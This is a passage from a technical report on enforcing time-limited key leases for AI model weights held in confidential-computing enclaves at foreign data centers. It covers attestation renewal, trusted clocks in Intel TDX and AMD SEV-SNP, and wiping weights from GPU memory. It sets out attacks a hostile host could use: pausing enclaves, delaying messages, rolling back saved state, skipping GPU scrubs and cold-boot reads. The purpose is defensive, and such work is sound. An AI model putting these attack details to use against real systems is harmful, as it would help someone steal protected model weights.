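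This helps against someone moving the work out of the data center, but not against someone capturing the data center, because a capture leaves the security chip and its certificate unchanged. Rezabek and colleagues trust the provider to protect its servers physically, reasoning that the harm to its reputation would outweigh anything it could gain by tampering. But a provider may have no choice if its own government orders it to tamper.

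### Loss of contact and deliberate refusal

If a captor cuts the link, the lease ends without anyone's decision, provided that the enclave's timer and software are reliable.

If the captor leaves the link up, the developer has to refuse the next renewal. Some refusals can be automatic, such as when a chip's certificate has been revoked, but no technical check will detect a change in who controls the building. Someone in the developer's home country has to learn of the seizure, have the authority to act on it and know which enclaves are at the site. The Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's reference design calls for operators to record who disabled key release, why, and what it affected. A developer would need a similar procedure for refusing renewals, preferably agreed and rehearsed before a crisis.

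The time it takes to notice a seizure adds to the exposure window. If the developer notices after a time D and the captor then blocks the refusal, the enclaves can run for up to

$$D + L$$

after the seizure. Suppose a captor takes over a site at noon, the developer finds out at 15:00, and the lease length is 6 hours. The last renewal could come just before 15:00, which would keep the model running until almost 21:00. If the captor had cut the link at noon, the model would have stopped by 18:00. A captor who wants to use the model should therefore leave the link alone for as long as the developer suspects nothing. A shorter lease would help after the developer noticed, but it would do nothing about the first three hours.

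Patidar and colleagues describe a milder response to failed attestations in Targon. When a machine fails attestation or becomes unreachable, Targon removes it from the pool that receives new work and restarts its jobs elsewhere. This keeps customers' future work away from a suspect machine, but does not by itself erase anything the machine already holds.

### How often a large cluster can renew

NVIDIA (2024) recommended "performing regular attestation" before deploying workloads in its release notes for the first general release of confidential computing on the H100 GPU. It was unclear whether "regular" also applied to a workload that was already running. The August 2025 release notes repeat the advice almost word for word and still give no interval, nor do the operations guide that NVIDIA (2025) published a few months later or the company's 2026 reference designs. In a joint article, Yeluri,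 Yoon and colleagues from Intel and NVIDIA wrote that policy determines how often attestation happens, and that it can happen at launch and periodically while the enclave runs. The developer therefore has to choose the interval.

Measured attestation times are short enough to allow frequent renewals. Schambach and colleagues attested an Intel confidential virtual machine with one NVIDIA H200 GPU 100 times, and each attestation took 1.16 seconds on average. Attestation would probably take longer in a deployment abroad. In the test, the verifier ran on the same server, the Intel certificates were already cached locally, and the verifier skipped both the signature check on the CPU quote and any GPU measurements it did not recognize.

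AMD's CPU report alone is much faster, taking about 4.4 milliseconds according to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026). A virtual machine produces its reports one at a time, so if ten threads each request a report at once, the last waits about 44 milliseconds. Heartbeats from a single enclave would rarely form such a queue.

Distance increases the renewal time. In *Bellerophon*, Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift found that an Intel attestation took 132 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and required eight trips across the network. At 100 milliseconds per trip, the network would add 0.8 seconds. Adding this to the result from Schambach and colleagues gives a rough estimate of 2 seconds for a renewal from another continent.

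A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight in each enclave would have 12,500 enclaves. With a 15-minute heartbeat, the home key service would receive about 14 renewal requests per second. At 2 seconds each, about 28 would be in progress at any time. Even if checking eight GPUs took eight times as long as checking one, only about 140 would be in progress, which a modest group of servers should be able to handle. The enclaves need to spread out their requests, especially after an outage, when all 12,500 may try to renew as soon as the link returns.

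Heartbeats every few minutes therefore look practical, although these experiments did not measure whether repeated attestation slows a model while it answers queries. The same cluster would also require checking about 111 GPU reports per second, and each check involves NVIDIA's services by default.

### Dependence on Intel and NVIDIA

A developer that owns the home key service may still need the chip makers to approve a renewal. Trustee, the open-source key-release software, sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's cloud verifier by default, according to NVIDIA's setup instructions. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this cloud verifier as the most secure option. A developer can run a verifier locally instead, but Intel (2026) notes that the local version still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

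Access to these services also depends on NVIDIA's terms. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 it would limit the rate of requests without an access key. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* still describes the keys as optional but says NVIDIA plans to require them for all production deployments. A developer that let its account lapse could leave all its enclaves unable to renew.

A long failure at NVIDIA or Intel could end all of a developer's leases worldwide, whereas a cable cut affects one region. The developer can reduce this risk by storing certificates, revocation data and reference values at home. Intel's current attestation scheme allows this. Jegan and colleagues explain that Intel abandoned an older scheme partly because each verification required contact with the company. For GPUs, NVIDIA's product terms (2026) cover Trust Outpost, software that stores reference values and revocation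 data locally.

Stored revocation data can be out of date, however. If the home key service accepts data up to 24 hours old and grants six-hour leases, an enclave on a revoked chip could keep running for up to 30 hours. The service also needs a rule for when the stored data expires during an outage. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires it to refuse, which is safer for the weights but could shut down honest sites.

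Bellerophon, the system that Jegan and colleagues built, removes the verifier, an approach called *non-interactive attestation*. The developer encrypts a program and its secrets, then encrypts the program's key for one particular machine. Anyone can compute that machine's public key from its manufacturer, firmware version, processor and operator, together with a set of published parameters. On the machine, an enclave from the manufacturer checks the program's measurement and releases the program's key if the measurement matches. A machine with the wrong firmware does not have the private key needed to decrypt the program's key.

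In tests with small programs, this took 27 milliseconds regardless of how far away the developer was. But a developer that no longer takes part in the launch cannot refuse it. Jegan and colleagues acknowledge that changing the launch policy means preparing a new program and invalidating the old secrets. The manufacturer replaces machines' keys periodically, but a hostile host can take a machine offline and keep its old key. The design also requires manufacturers to change how they issue keys. The prototype ran on small Intel computers without confidential GPUs.

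Jegan and colleagues suggest that programs needing live decisions could add their own online checks. For a lease, the encrypted package could contain an identity key that the enclave uses to sign each heartbeat. The home key service would check that signature without contacting Intel or NVIDIA, and could still refuse to renew the lease.

A developer could get much of this benefit with existing hardware. After one full attestation, the enclave could sign most heartbeats with the identity key it generated at startup and send fresh hardware evidence only once a day. The launch measurement would not change between these daily checks, so the main drawback is that the developer would be slower to detect revoked chips, GPU changes and newly loaded software. The developer could still refuse a renewal at any heartbeat, and a brief failure at a chip maker would no longer shut down the model.

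## How an enclave measures time on a host it does not trust

If a captor cuts the link to the home key service, the lease ends only when the enclave's own timer reaches the deadline. On an ordinary server, whoever runs the machine can change almost every clock that software reads. The operating system keeps the date and usually corrects it from time servers on the network. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can adjust the time each one sees and controls when each one runs. A host with these powers could keep a six-hour lease alive for months by setting the clock back every few hours.

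To enforce a lease, the enclave has to measure the time since it sent its last successful request, but it doesn't need the date. A host can interfere with this measurement by slowing the clock, delaying messages or pausing the enclave. Processor makers have largely dealt with slowed clocks, and a careful protocol can make delays harmless, but software inside the enclave cannot run while the enclave is paused.

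### Clocks the host can change

The natural timer for a lease is the processor's *time stamp counter* (TSC). On recent Intel chips it rises at a fixed rate, however fast the processor is running. But privileged software can overwrite it, and a hypervisor can shift or scale the value a virtual machine reads.

*T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) compared the other clocks available on Intel-compatible servers. The operating system could change the TSC, the motherboard's high-precision timer and the clock on a network card. It could not change the clock in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, but it relayed the chip's messages and could delay a reading until after a lease had expired. A signed TPM reading also took 50 to 600 milliseconds. The TPM's clock may still be open to tampering. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which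 an attacker misconfigured a TPM so that its clock ran up to 32.5% fast or slow.

Intel's first enclave technology, SGX, which protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines, originally came with a trusted time service and counters that can only go up. This was much closer to what a lease needs. Intel intended the time service for "timer-based policy enforcement on offline platforms." It never suited data centers, because Intel's server hardware lacks the component that provides it. Intel later removed the service from all Linux systems, starting with version 2.9 of its development kit. Intel's customer support has since suggested that an enclave open an encrypted connection to a trusted time server, but that would not work during a cable cut.

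T-LEASE tried to make the ordinary timestamp counter (TSC) trustworthy for SGX programs. Newer SGX chips let an enclave read the TSC directly, so the operating system can tamper with it only by interrupting the enclave first. Trach and colleagues had the enclave detect every interruption. After each one, the enclave discarded its lease and requested a new one, because it could not measure how long the interruption had lasted.

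Trach and colleagues also checked the counter's speed. The processor's random number generator runs at its own fixed rate, so the enclave timed six random-number instructions and rejected results outside the normal range of about 7,000 to 10,500 cycles. This range was wide enough that an attacker could usually slow the counter by 40% or speed it up by 45% without detection. To be safe against this, the server's record of the lease would have to last 2.64 times as long as the enclave's, but they used a factor of 2 as a compromise.

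The design added at most 5% overhead in most tests, but it could not support a six-hour lease on a foreign site. Each renewal exchange had to finish between two interruptions of the enclave thread. The thread ran for an average of 15 milliseconds between interruptions, or 650 milliseconds with the highest scheduling priority, while a renewal from another continent might take about 2 seconds. If the cable failed, the next interruption would end the lease.

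### Protected counters in TDX and SEV-SNP

Confidential virtual machines have a better clock. In Intel's TDX, a small piece of Intel software called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the protected machine. The module provides a virtual TSC that starts at zero when the host creates the machine and only moves forward (Intel, 2025). Neither the host nor the machine can change it afterwards. If the host alters the register that adjusts the underlying counter, the module returns an error instead of running the protected machine, as the Intel engineer Jun Nakajima explained on a Linux mailing list. Tampering with the register therefore stops the protected machine without giving it the wrong time.

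The host still chooses the counter's frequency when it creates the enclave, anywhere from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz. This is safe if the enclave's software uses the frequency the TDX module reports. If a programmer instead assumed 2.5 gigahertz and a hostile host chose 100 megahertz, the enclave would count time 25 times too slowly, and a six-hour lease would last 150 hours.

Two other clocks in TDX remain under the host's control. The real-time clock, which gives the date, depends on a value from the host, and Intel tells software to treat it as "untrusted and insecure." The enclave also has to request from the host the timer that would normally wake a program at a set time. So an enclave can reliably check whether its deadline has passed, but it can't rely on a timer to trigger that check.

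AMD's equivalent technology, SEV-SNP, has an optional feature called Secure TSC. The hypervisor normally controls the counter values a virtual machine reads, and Secure TSC stops it from making time run backwards or far too fast (Dadhania, *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, 2023). As with TDX, the host requests a frequency when it creates the machine. AMD's security processor then sets the counter's scale and offset (slides for the same talk, Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023).

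Host software took longer to support Secure TSC. In August 2025, Christopherson (2025) and other Linux developers were still reviewing the eleventh version of the code that lets the standard Linux hypervisor offer it. A developer should therefore confirm that Secure TSC is on before granting a lease to an AMD machine. On either company's chips, the enclave's operating system must also take its time from the protected counter, since Linux can otherwise use a clock supplied by the hypervisor. The developer can build this setting into the measured software image.

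The reported frequency may be slightly wrong even without an attack. *Use TSC_FACTOR for Secure TSC frequency calculation* (Dadhania, 2025) reports that the figure AMD's hardware gave to Linux was typically about 0.2% off the actual average, and adds a correction. If the counter ran 0.2% slower than reported, a six-hour lease would last an extra 43 seconds.

### Delayed messages

Delays matter most to an enclave that sets its clock over the network. In the usual protocol, NTP, a computer notes when it sends a request (T₁) and receives the reply (T₄), and the server reports when it received the request (T₂) and answered (T₃). The computer then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's:

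$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}$$

The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If a host delays the reply by an hour, T₄ is an hour later and θ falls by 30 minutes. The computer then sets its clock half an hour slow, and a lease set to expire at a particular time of day would run half an hour longer.

In Roughtime, a protocol that began at Google, the server signs the current time together with a nonce from the client, so the host can't replay an old reply. But the host can still deliver an authentic reply late. The signed time is therefore only the earliest the current time could be, and the enclave needs a local timer to limit how much later it might be.

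A separate time protocol would add little because the lease exchange already includes a nonce and a signature, and any delay in the exchange only shortens the lease.

Delays can also cause an enclave to misjudge the speed of its counter. *Triad* (2023) proposed a trusted clock shared by a cluster of enclaves, which use one another and an outside time server to recover after interruptions. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) found weaknesses in how these enclaves calibrated their clocks and corrected one another. Each enclave measured its counter's frequency over short exchanges with the time server, so an attacker could distort the result by delaying a few messages. In a later test by Bettinger and colleagues, a Triad clock under attack lost 93 milliseconds every second.

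A developer could include the home service's time in each grant so that the enclave can independently check the processor's reported frequency. The longer the enclave measures, the less one delayed message distorts the result. If it measures its counter between two heartbeats 15 minutes apart and discards any exchange that takes more than 2 seconds, a delay can distort the measured frequency by only about 2/900, or 0.2%.

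Another weakness of Triad was that its enclaves adopted the fastest clock in the group, so one compromised host could push the clocks of honest machines far ahead. If those machines held leases, they would all treat the leases as expired and wipe their weights.

TriHaRd, which Bettinger and colleagues designed to replace Triad, never lets one enclave set another's clock. An enclave must first agree with the outside time server. It then compares its clock with its neighbours' after each interruption, or every 1.5 seconds if there are none, and stops giving out the time if too few of them agree. In tests across several machines, the clocks stayed within 1 millisecond of the reference. When the researchers attacked one of three enclaves on a single server, its clock stayed within 130 microseconds, but the enclave could give out timestamps only 60% of the time.

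These results hold only if the attacker controls a minority of the hosts. A cluster of 2f + 1 machines tolerates f hostile ones, but someone who seizes a data center controls all of them. The time server would also have to be outside the building, so cutting a cable could make it unreachable. For a lease on a foreign site, the protected counters in TDX and SEV-SNP are a better basis than a vote among neighbouring machines.

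### Paused enclaves

A hypervisor can stop giving an enclave processor time. Suppose a captor pauses an enclave two hours into a six-hour lease and leaves the server switched on for ten days. The protected counter keeps rising, but nothing inside the enclave can read it. The deadline passes without the wipe routine running, so the weight key and the decrypted weights stay in protected memory. The copies in GPU memory also remain, because the software that would order the GPU to clear them is paused.

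The captor can't use the model during those ten days, and if the enclave resumes, its counter will show that the lease ended long ago. But a captor who wants the weights themselves can spend as long as they like attacking the hardware. Research on trusted time tends to leave this attacker out. Bettinger and colleagues assume that an attacker wants to keep the time service available, which fits a captor who wants answers from the model but not one who wants to extract the weights.

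Pausing is the hardest of the three attacks to defend against because enclaves hide data and protect software from changes but don't guarantee that the software will run. *MammothDP* (2026), a paper on private machine learning, notes that such guarantees are typically impossible when an adversary controls the platform and can start and stop enclaves freely. Wiping on time would require such a guarantee. A better clock or a shorter lease can't help, since the enclave still has to execute an instruction after the deadline. A fix would probably have to be in hardware, such as a timer that destroys the enclave's memory encryption key whether or not its code is running.

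An operator might also try to stop the counter by putting the whole server to sleep. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes sleep and TDX as incompatible. Linux won't start TDX if hibernation is enabled, and it disables the common sleep state S3 when TDX is on. But a hostile operator can modify Linux, so the developer should test what sleep does to an enclave and its counter on the actual hardware.

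When a paused enclave resumes, it should read the protected counter before it answers a query or accepts a message. If the deadline has passed, it should wipe immediately, even if a grant from before the pause is waiting in its network queue. This is tricky to program because a virtual machine continues from the exact instruction where it stopped and may not detect the pause.

The deadline check has to be part of the code that answers queries. A separate watchdog program would be unsafe because the host schedules each of the virtual machine's virtual processors, and could pause the one running the watchdog while the others keep serving. If the server checks the counter before it releases each small batch of output, the host gains very little by pausing any one processor.

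A host could still pause the enclave after it checks the lease but before it releases the output, then resume it after expiry and receive one late batch. T-LEASE prevented this with a processor feature that cancels the output if an interruption occurs after the check. For a six-hour lease, preventing a few late words of text probably doesn't justify that complexity.

The developer could also require an enclave to renew its lease after any long pause, even if the lease has time left. This would limit what a captor could do with repeated pauses, but if an honest operator paused a machine during a cable cut, the site would lose a model it was still allowed to run. With a reliable counter, the ordinary deadline check should be enough.

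### Counting only the time spent running

An enclave's clock can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a toolkit that offers two measures of time. RISC-V is an open processor design, and Keyfort is mainly for cars and small connected devices.

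Keyfort's global time is the number of clock ticks since the device last restarted. On a standard RISC-V chip, any firmware with the highest privilege level can overwrite the register that holds this count. At startup, Keyfort blocks access to this register for everything except the *security monitor*, the trusted firmware that manages the enclaves. Enclaves can read the count through a read-only copy.

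Enclave-local time leaves out pauses. The security monitor notes the global count whenever the processor enters or leaves an enclave, and adds up the time spent inside. This suits a car feature that the owner pays for by the minute, because the owner shouldn't be billed for interruptions. A key lease has to use the global count instead. Otherwise, a captor could run the enclave for only 10 minutes a day and make a six-hour lease last 36 days.

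The trusted-time part of Keyfort takes up about 50 of the toolkit's 750 lines of code. Wilde and colleagues assume that the attacker can't compromise the chip, and they did not work with GPUs or large models.

### Restarts and old copies

Keyfort's global count returns to zero when the device restarts, and a TDX counter starts from zero in every new virtual machine. Neither can therefore be used to check a deadline set before the restart.

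A developer might have an enclave save its lease, in encrypted form, to the server's disk so that it can survive a reboot during an outage. Suppose the enclave saves a record at noon showing six hours left. The host can't read or edit the record, but it can keep a copy. It could then carry out a *rollback attack*, restarting the enclave and restoring the noon copy every six hours so that the model runs forever on one lease.

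*MammothDP* deals with a similar problem. Its enclave has a *privacy budget*, a limit on how much the system may reveal about the people in its training data. Restoring an old saved state would give back budget the enclave had already used, so a restarted enclave must accept only the latest state.

The usual defense is a *monotonic counter*, a stored number that can only go up. Keyfort keeps these counters in the security monitor. The enclave increases its counter whenever it saves its state and puts the new value in the saved copy. When it restarts, it compares the saved value with the counter and rejects the copy if they differ. In tests by Wilde and colleagues, this protection added less than 1.5% overhead.

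A monotonic counter can't fully solve the problem for leases, because it counts saves and not hours. If a captor switches the server off for a week, the noon record is still the latest one and allows another six hours. The enclave would also need a trusted clock that keeps running while the power is off.

The simplest safe rule is never to save a lease. The enclave keeps its deadline and the weight key only in protected memory, and any restart ends the lease. A server that crashes during a cable cut therefore can't run the model again until the link returns, but this drawback seems acceptable because the rule prevents this kind of rollback.

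Moving a running enclave to another server can also allow rollback, since the new machine has its own counter. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) notes that counters can't prevent rollback if the migration system leaves them behind. Its solution carries the old value across as an offset and stops the process if that value doesn't load correctly.

Keyfort also prevents the original and the copy from running at the same time. The security monitors disable the source enclave before they activate the new one, and if the move times out, they resume the source and destroy the copy. A move took 0.7 seconds for enclaves with up to 16 kilobytes of saved state, which is far smaller than a large model's weights. A developer with leased enclaves could avoid the problem by forbidding migration and requiring the new server to request its own first grant. On Intel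 hardware, the attestation includes a hash of any helper enclaves attached to the virtual machine, such as one that handles migration, so the home key service can refuse a machine that has one.

### The corrected exposure window

The six-hour exposure window assumed a perfect clock and an instant wipe. Let ε be the clock error, meaning the largest fraction by which one second on the enclave's counter can exceed a real second, and let W be the time needed to wipe. If the enclave keeps running, the time from the last successful renewal until its secrets are gone is at most

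$$L(1 + \varepsilon) + W$$

If a clock runs slow by a fraction s, then ε = s/(1 − s). A clock that is 40% slow stretches a six-hour lease to ten hours, because it needs ten real hours to count six. The clock errors above would have the following effects on a six-hour lease:

| Clock | Slow by | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Within NTP's usual tolerance | 0.0015% | 0.3 seconds |
| AMD's Secure TSC without Dadhania's correction, if slow | 0.2% | 43 seconds |
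| Triad under attack | 9.3% | 37 minutes |
| Misconfigured TPM | 32.5% | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| Largest slowdown that T-LEASE's speed check usually misses | 40% | 4 hours |

With a protected counter, a developer could allow for a 1% clock error and add less than four minutes to the limit. Clock error would then matter much less than the choice of L. If the captor leaves the link up, it would also matter much less than D, the time it takes to notice the seizure, and the limit would become D + L(1 + ε) + W.

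Pausing an enclave does not give the model more time to answer queries, except possibly for one last batch, but it removes the limit on how long the secrets can stay in memory. The home key service can't distinguish a paused enclave from a wiped one, because both stop sending heartbeats. After L(1 + ε) + W, the developer can treat a silent site as out of service, but should not record its copy of the weights as erased.

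## What a lapsed lease erases and what it leaves behind

An enclave needs the weight key only to load a model. Once it has decrypted the files and copied the weights into GPU memory, the GPUs compute on the unencrypted weights without the key. If the enclave erased only the key when its lease lapsed, nobody could restart the model, but the running copy would keep answering queries for as long as the power stayed on. The enclave's code therefore also has to stop serving the model and overwrite the weights.

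An enclave could even erase the weight key as soon as it finishes loading the weights. Anyone who later broke into its memory would get the weights, but not a key that might also open encrypted files elsewhere. But if the inference software failed two hours into a cable cut, the enclave would have to wait for the link to return before it could reload the weights. An enclave that still had the key could reload them from disk and serve for the rest of its lease. If each site has its own key, a thief who already has the weights gains little from the key, so keeping it until the deadline seems reasonable.

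### What a lapse removes

| Item | Does a lapse remove it? | By what step | Who or what could prevent that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight key in the enclave | Yes | The enclave overwrites it | A host that pauses the enclave, or a bug that misses a copy |
| Decrypted weights in GPU memory | Yes | The GPU overwrites its memory on the enclave's order | A host that pauses the enclave, or an intruder who controls its software |
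| Copies of the weights in CPU memory | Yes, if the software finds them all | The enclave overwrites them and shuts down | The same, and the host can delay the final teardown |
| Cached user context | Yes | The GPU overwrites it along with the weights | The same as for the weights |
| Fine-tuned adapters | Only the loaded copies | The GPU overwrites them along with the weights | The same as for the weights |
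| Encrypted files on disk | No | None | Not applicable |
| Replicas in other enclaves | Not until their own leases lapse | Each enclave wipes at its own deadline | A host that pauses them, or a home key service that keeps renewing |
| Master key at home | No | The developer can destroy it separately | Anyone who has kept a backup |
| Data that someone copied out earlier | No | None | Not applicable |

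The cached user context is mostly the *KV cache*, where a model keeps intermediate results for each conversation to avoid recomputing them for every new word. It reflects what users typed, so a complete wipe protects customers as well as the developer.

If a customer has trained an adapter (a small add-on to the model) inside the enclave and not yet saved it, a lapse destroys the only copy. The software should therefore save new adapters to disk, encrypted with a key that will still exist after the lapse.

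The disk may also hold a second encrypted copy of the weights, because NVIDIA's reference design lets an enclave write decrypted weights to its own encrypted storage if the developer's policy allows it. A different key protects this copy, and erasing the weight key doesn't stop that key from decrypting it. The developer should either forbid such copies or keep the second key only in the enclave's memory, where the wipe routine can erase it.

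A lapsed lease does not affect copies of the weights that have already left the enclave. Writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique points out that attestation does not remove an export function from an approved application. The developer has to find and remove such functions before approving the software. A captor may also have collected many of the model's answers, which it could use to train an imitation.

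### Erasing data by destroying its key

Destroying a key is a recognized way to erase encrypted data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current revision of SP 800-88, NIST's reference on erasing storage media, calls it *cryptographic erase*. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, even for a very large disk. The encrypted data stays where it is, but reading it would then require breaking the encryption.

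The July 2025 draft of the revision requires an owner who uses cryptographic erase to have encrypted all the data before storing it, to know where the keys are, and to erase every copy of them. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on the method when someone has backed up a key outside the device, unless the owner is highly confident about how that copy was stored and managed. According to NIST (2025), the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

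When a lease lapses, the home key service keeps one copy of the key so that it can restart the model later. The files abroad are therefore locked but not erased. A hostile host can copy them on the first day of the deployment and keep them for decades in case the key leaks. Someone might steal the key from the home service, or might have extracted it from an enclave before the lapse.

The host might also recover the weight key from the first grant, which it relayed to the enclave. That message contains the weight key, encrypted to the enclave's transport key. If the host kept a copy and broke the encryption years later, perhaps with a quantum computer, it would get the weight key without opening an enclave. The first grant should therefore use quantum-resistant encryption.

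The developer can complete the erasure if it encrypts each site's files with a different key. After a seizure, it would destroy that site's key at home, along with every backup. A later break-in at the home service could not expose the seized files, and the other sites would keep running. If all the sites shared one key, the developer would have to re-encrypt the weights and send new files to every other site before destroying the key.

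Destroying a site's key as a precaution is also fairly easy to recover from. If the dispute ended, the developer could encrypt the weights again and resend them. A 1-terabyte (TB) model takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

### Overwriting secrets in software

Overwriting a key so that nobody can recover it is called *zeroization*. NIST says the key-erasure advice in the final revision of SP 800-88 is based on the zeroization rules in ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic modules. Ordinary software can defeat zeroization in several ways.

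One cause is the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Compilers remove steps that don't affect a program's result. If a program overwrites a key with zeros and never reads that memory again, the compiler may remove the overwrite. To prevent this, programmers have to use special functions that the compiler must keep.

Other copies of the key are easy to overlook. Python can duplicate a value without giving the programmer a way to overwrite the duplicate. Encryption libraries expand a key into a longer table before using it, and anyone who finds the table can work out the key. The operating system may also have saved part of the memory to disk, either to free up RAM or to record a crash.

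Deleting a model can also leave its weights in GPU memory. PyTorch, a widely used framework for running models, marks the space as free but normally keeps it for later use, with the old weights still in it. Inference software may have rearranged some weights into a faster format, which can leave a second copy. The safest approach is to overwrite all the GPU memory that the enclave can use, without trying to work out which parts held weights.

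Tearing down the enclave afterwards makes any copies that the software missed in CPU memory unreadable. The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a temporary key, and tearing down the virtual machine destroys this key, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). But an enclave can only halt itself. The host decides when to tear it down, and a captor could leave the halted machine in place with its memory key still in the processor. The enclave should therefore overwrite what it can before it halts.

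A sensible wipe routine would run in this order:

1. Stop accepting queries and abandon any that are in progress.
2. Overwrite the weight key and any other decryption keys.
3. Order every GPU to overwrite all its usable memory.
4. Read the GPU memory back to check that the weights are gone.
5. Overwrite the copies in CPU memory.
6. Sign a record of the wipe and halt.

Erasure starts with the keys because overwriting them takes almost no time. GPU memory comes before CPU memory because the processor encrypts CPU memory, but most current AI servers don't encrypt GPU memory.

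### Whether GPUs encrypt their memory

NVIDIA's current data-center GPUs keep the weights in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that confidential mode on the Hopper and Blackwell generations controls who may read this memory but does not encrypt its contents. The GPU reads the weights for every step of its work, and the paper argues that encrypting HBM would slow each read too much.

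Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, agree that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories," which could suggest otherwise, but they probably mean the keys that protect data on its way into and out of the GPU, since their paper places the encryption engines there.

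At least one NVIDIA product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, does encrypt traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, according to NVIDIA's release notes. These chips are outside the GPU package, so an attacker could reach the wiring more easily. However, the mode described in the notes allows only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, far too few for a 1 TB model. For the newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for GPU memory but does not specify encryption. A developer should find out whether the memory is encrypted before relying on that protection.

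Encrypted GPU memory would make a lapse more reliable, because the hardware could make all the weights unreadable by destroying one small key. On Hopper and Blackwell, a hardware timer would have to clear GPU memory as well as destroy the processor's memory key, because otherwise the weights would remain readable in the GPUs.

### Resets and leftover data

GPUs can already clear their memory. When a GPU resets to switch confidential mode on or off, a lock blocks access to its memory until the firmware has scrubbed it (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). Gu and colleagues also describe a security processor on the GPU that can trigger a reset, deleting the session keys and wiping the memory before the rest of the server can read it.

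These resets mainly protect one customer's data from the next customer. A captor who wants the weights can avoid resetting the GPU. The hypervisor also typically handles a virtual machine's device reset requests, so it could ignore one from the enclave. The wipe routine should overwrite the memory first and use a reset only as a backup.

The GPU driver provides another backup. When the driver inside the enclave shuts down, it loses the keys for its connection to the GPU. The GPU will not accept a new connection until it is reset, which scrubs the memory. Until then, the leftover weights would remain in memory, but nobody could use them through ordinary commands.

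Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the scrubbing process on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The enclave's driver signs its scrubbing commands, so the host can't change them unnoticed. But the *semaphores* on that channel, which signal to the driver that a command has finished, were unprotected. A hostile host might therefore be able to make an unfinished scrub look complete. An enclave can guard against this by reading the memory back through the GPU's encrypted copy path. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. Because much of the GPU firmware is closed to inspection, they had to infer parts of the process from patents and driver behavior.

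Data remains in memory after the power is cut because the chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which takes time to leak away. At normal temperatures most of the data fades within seconds, but chilling the chips can preserve it for minutes or longer. In a *cold-boot attack*, someone cuts the power, then quickly restarts the machine or moves its memory to another one to read what is left. Encryption protects the CPU memory against this. For GPU memory, the main defenses are the lock on reset and the difficulty of removing chips that share a package with the processor.

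Like NVIDIA, Gu and colleagues leave sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. They note that opening the package to probe the memory is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That would discourage a thief with a single server, but a government that had seized 100,000 GPUs could sacrifice many of them. If each enclave splits the same model across eight GPUs in the same way, the government needs to read each eighth of the weights successfully only once, and the readings can come from different servers. Many attempts take time, though, and a working wipe limits that time to the length of the lease.

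### Wiping and reloading a 1 TB model

A 1 TB model spread evenly over eight GPUs takes up 125 gigabytes (GB) on each. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* puts the usable memory of a B200 GPU at 183 GB, so eight B200s would have about 460 GB left for user context and other working data.

The time needed to overwrite the weights depends on how fast the GPU can write to its own memory. VentureBeat gives a memory bandwidth of about 8 TB per second for each GPU in NVIDIA's Blackwell GB300 system, and about 22 TB per second for Rubin. At the Blackwell speed, a GPU could overwrite its share in

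$$\frac{125\ \text{GB}}{8{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.016\ \text{seconds}$$

All eight GPUs can do this at once, so the whole model would also take about 0.016 seconds.

Reloading is much slower because the weights have to travel from the CPU to each GPU over an encrypted connection. In the benchmark tests, this connection carried about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Adding CPU threads did not help, because roughly one CPU core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU. In another of the paper's tests, the rate was 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second without confidential mode.

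| Task | Speed per GPU | Time with all eight GPUs in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the weights on Blackwell | 8 TB/s | 0.016 seconds |
| Overwrite the weights on Rubin | 22 TB/s | 0.006 seconds |
| Overwrite all 183 GB of usable memory on each Blackwell GPU | 8 TB/s | 0.023 seconds |
| Reload without confidential mode | 51.6 GB/s | 2.4 seconds |
| Reload in confidential mode, faster test | 10 GB/s | 12.5 seconds |
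| Reload in confidential mode, slower test | 3.5 GB/s | 36 seconds |

Real wipes would take somewhat longer, because software rarely reaches the full memory speed. Even at a tenth of that speed, Blackwell GPUs would overwrite the weights in about 0.16 seconds, so W, the wipe time in the exposure window, is negligible next to a lease of several hours. The wipe could take much longer, as long as a reload, if a carelessly written routine sent zeros from the CPU to each GPU over the encrypted connection. Wiping a full copy of the weights in CPU memory would also add several seconds, because CPU memory is slower.

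The reload times are minimums. To load all eight GPUs at 10 GB per second each, the server would have to read and decrypt 80 GB of files every second. If its disks supplied 10 GB per second in total, the reload would take 100 seconds. The enclave also has to start up and pass attestation, neither of which the benchmark measured, and prepare the inference software.

A restart would probably take minutes even after the link returned, and the developer has to weigh this delay when it chooses the lease length. If the encrypted files stay in place, the site at least doesn't have to download the model again.

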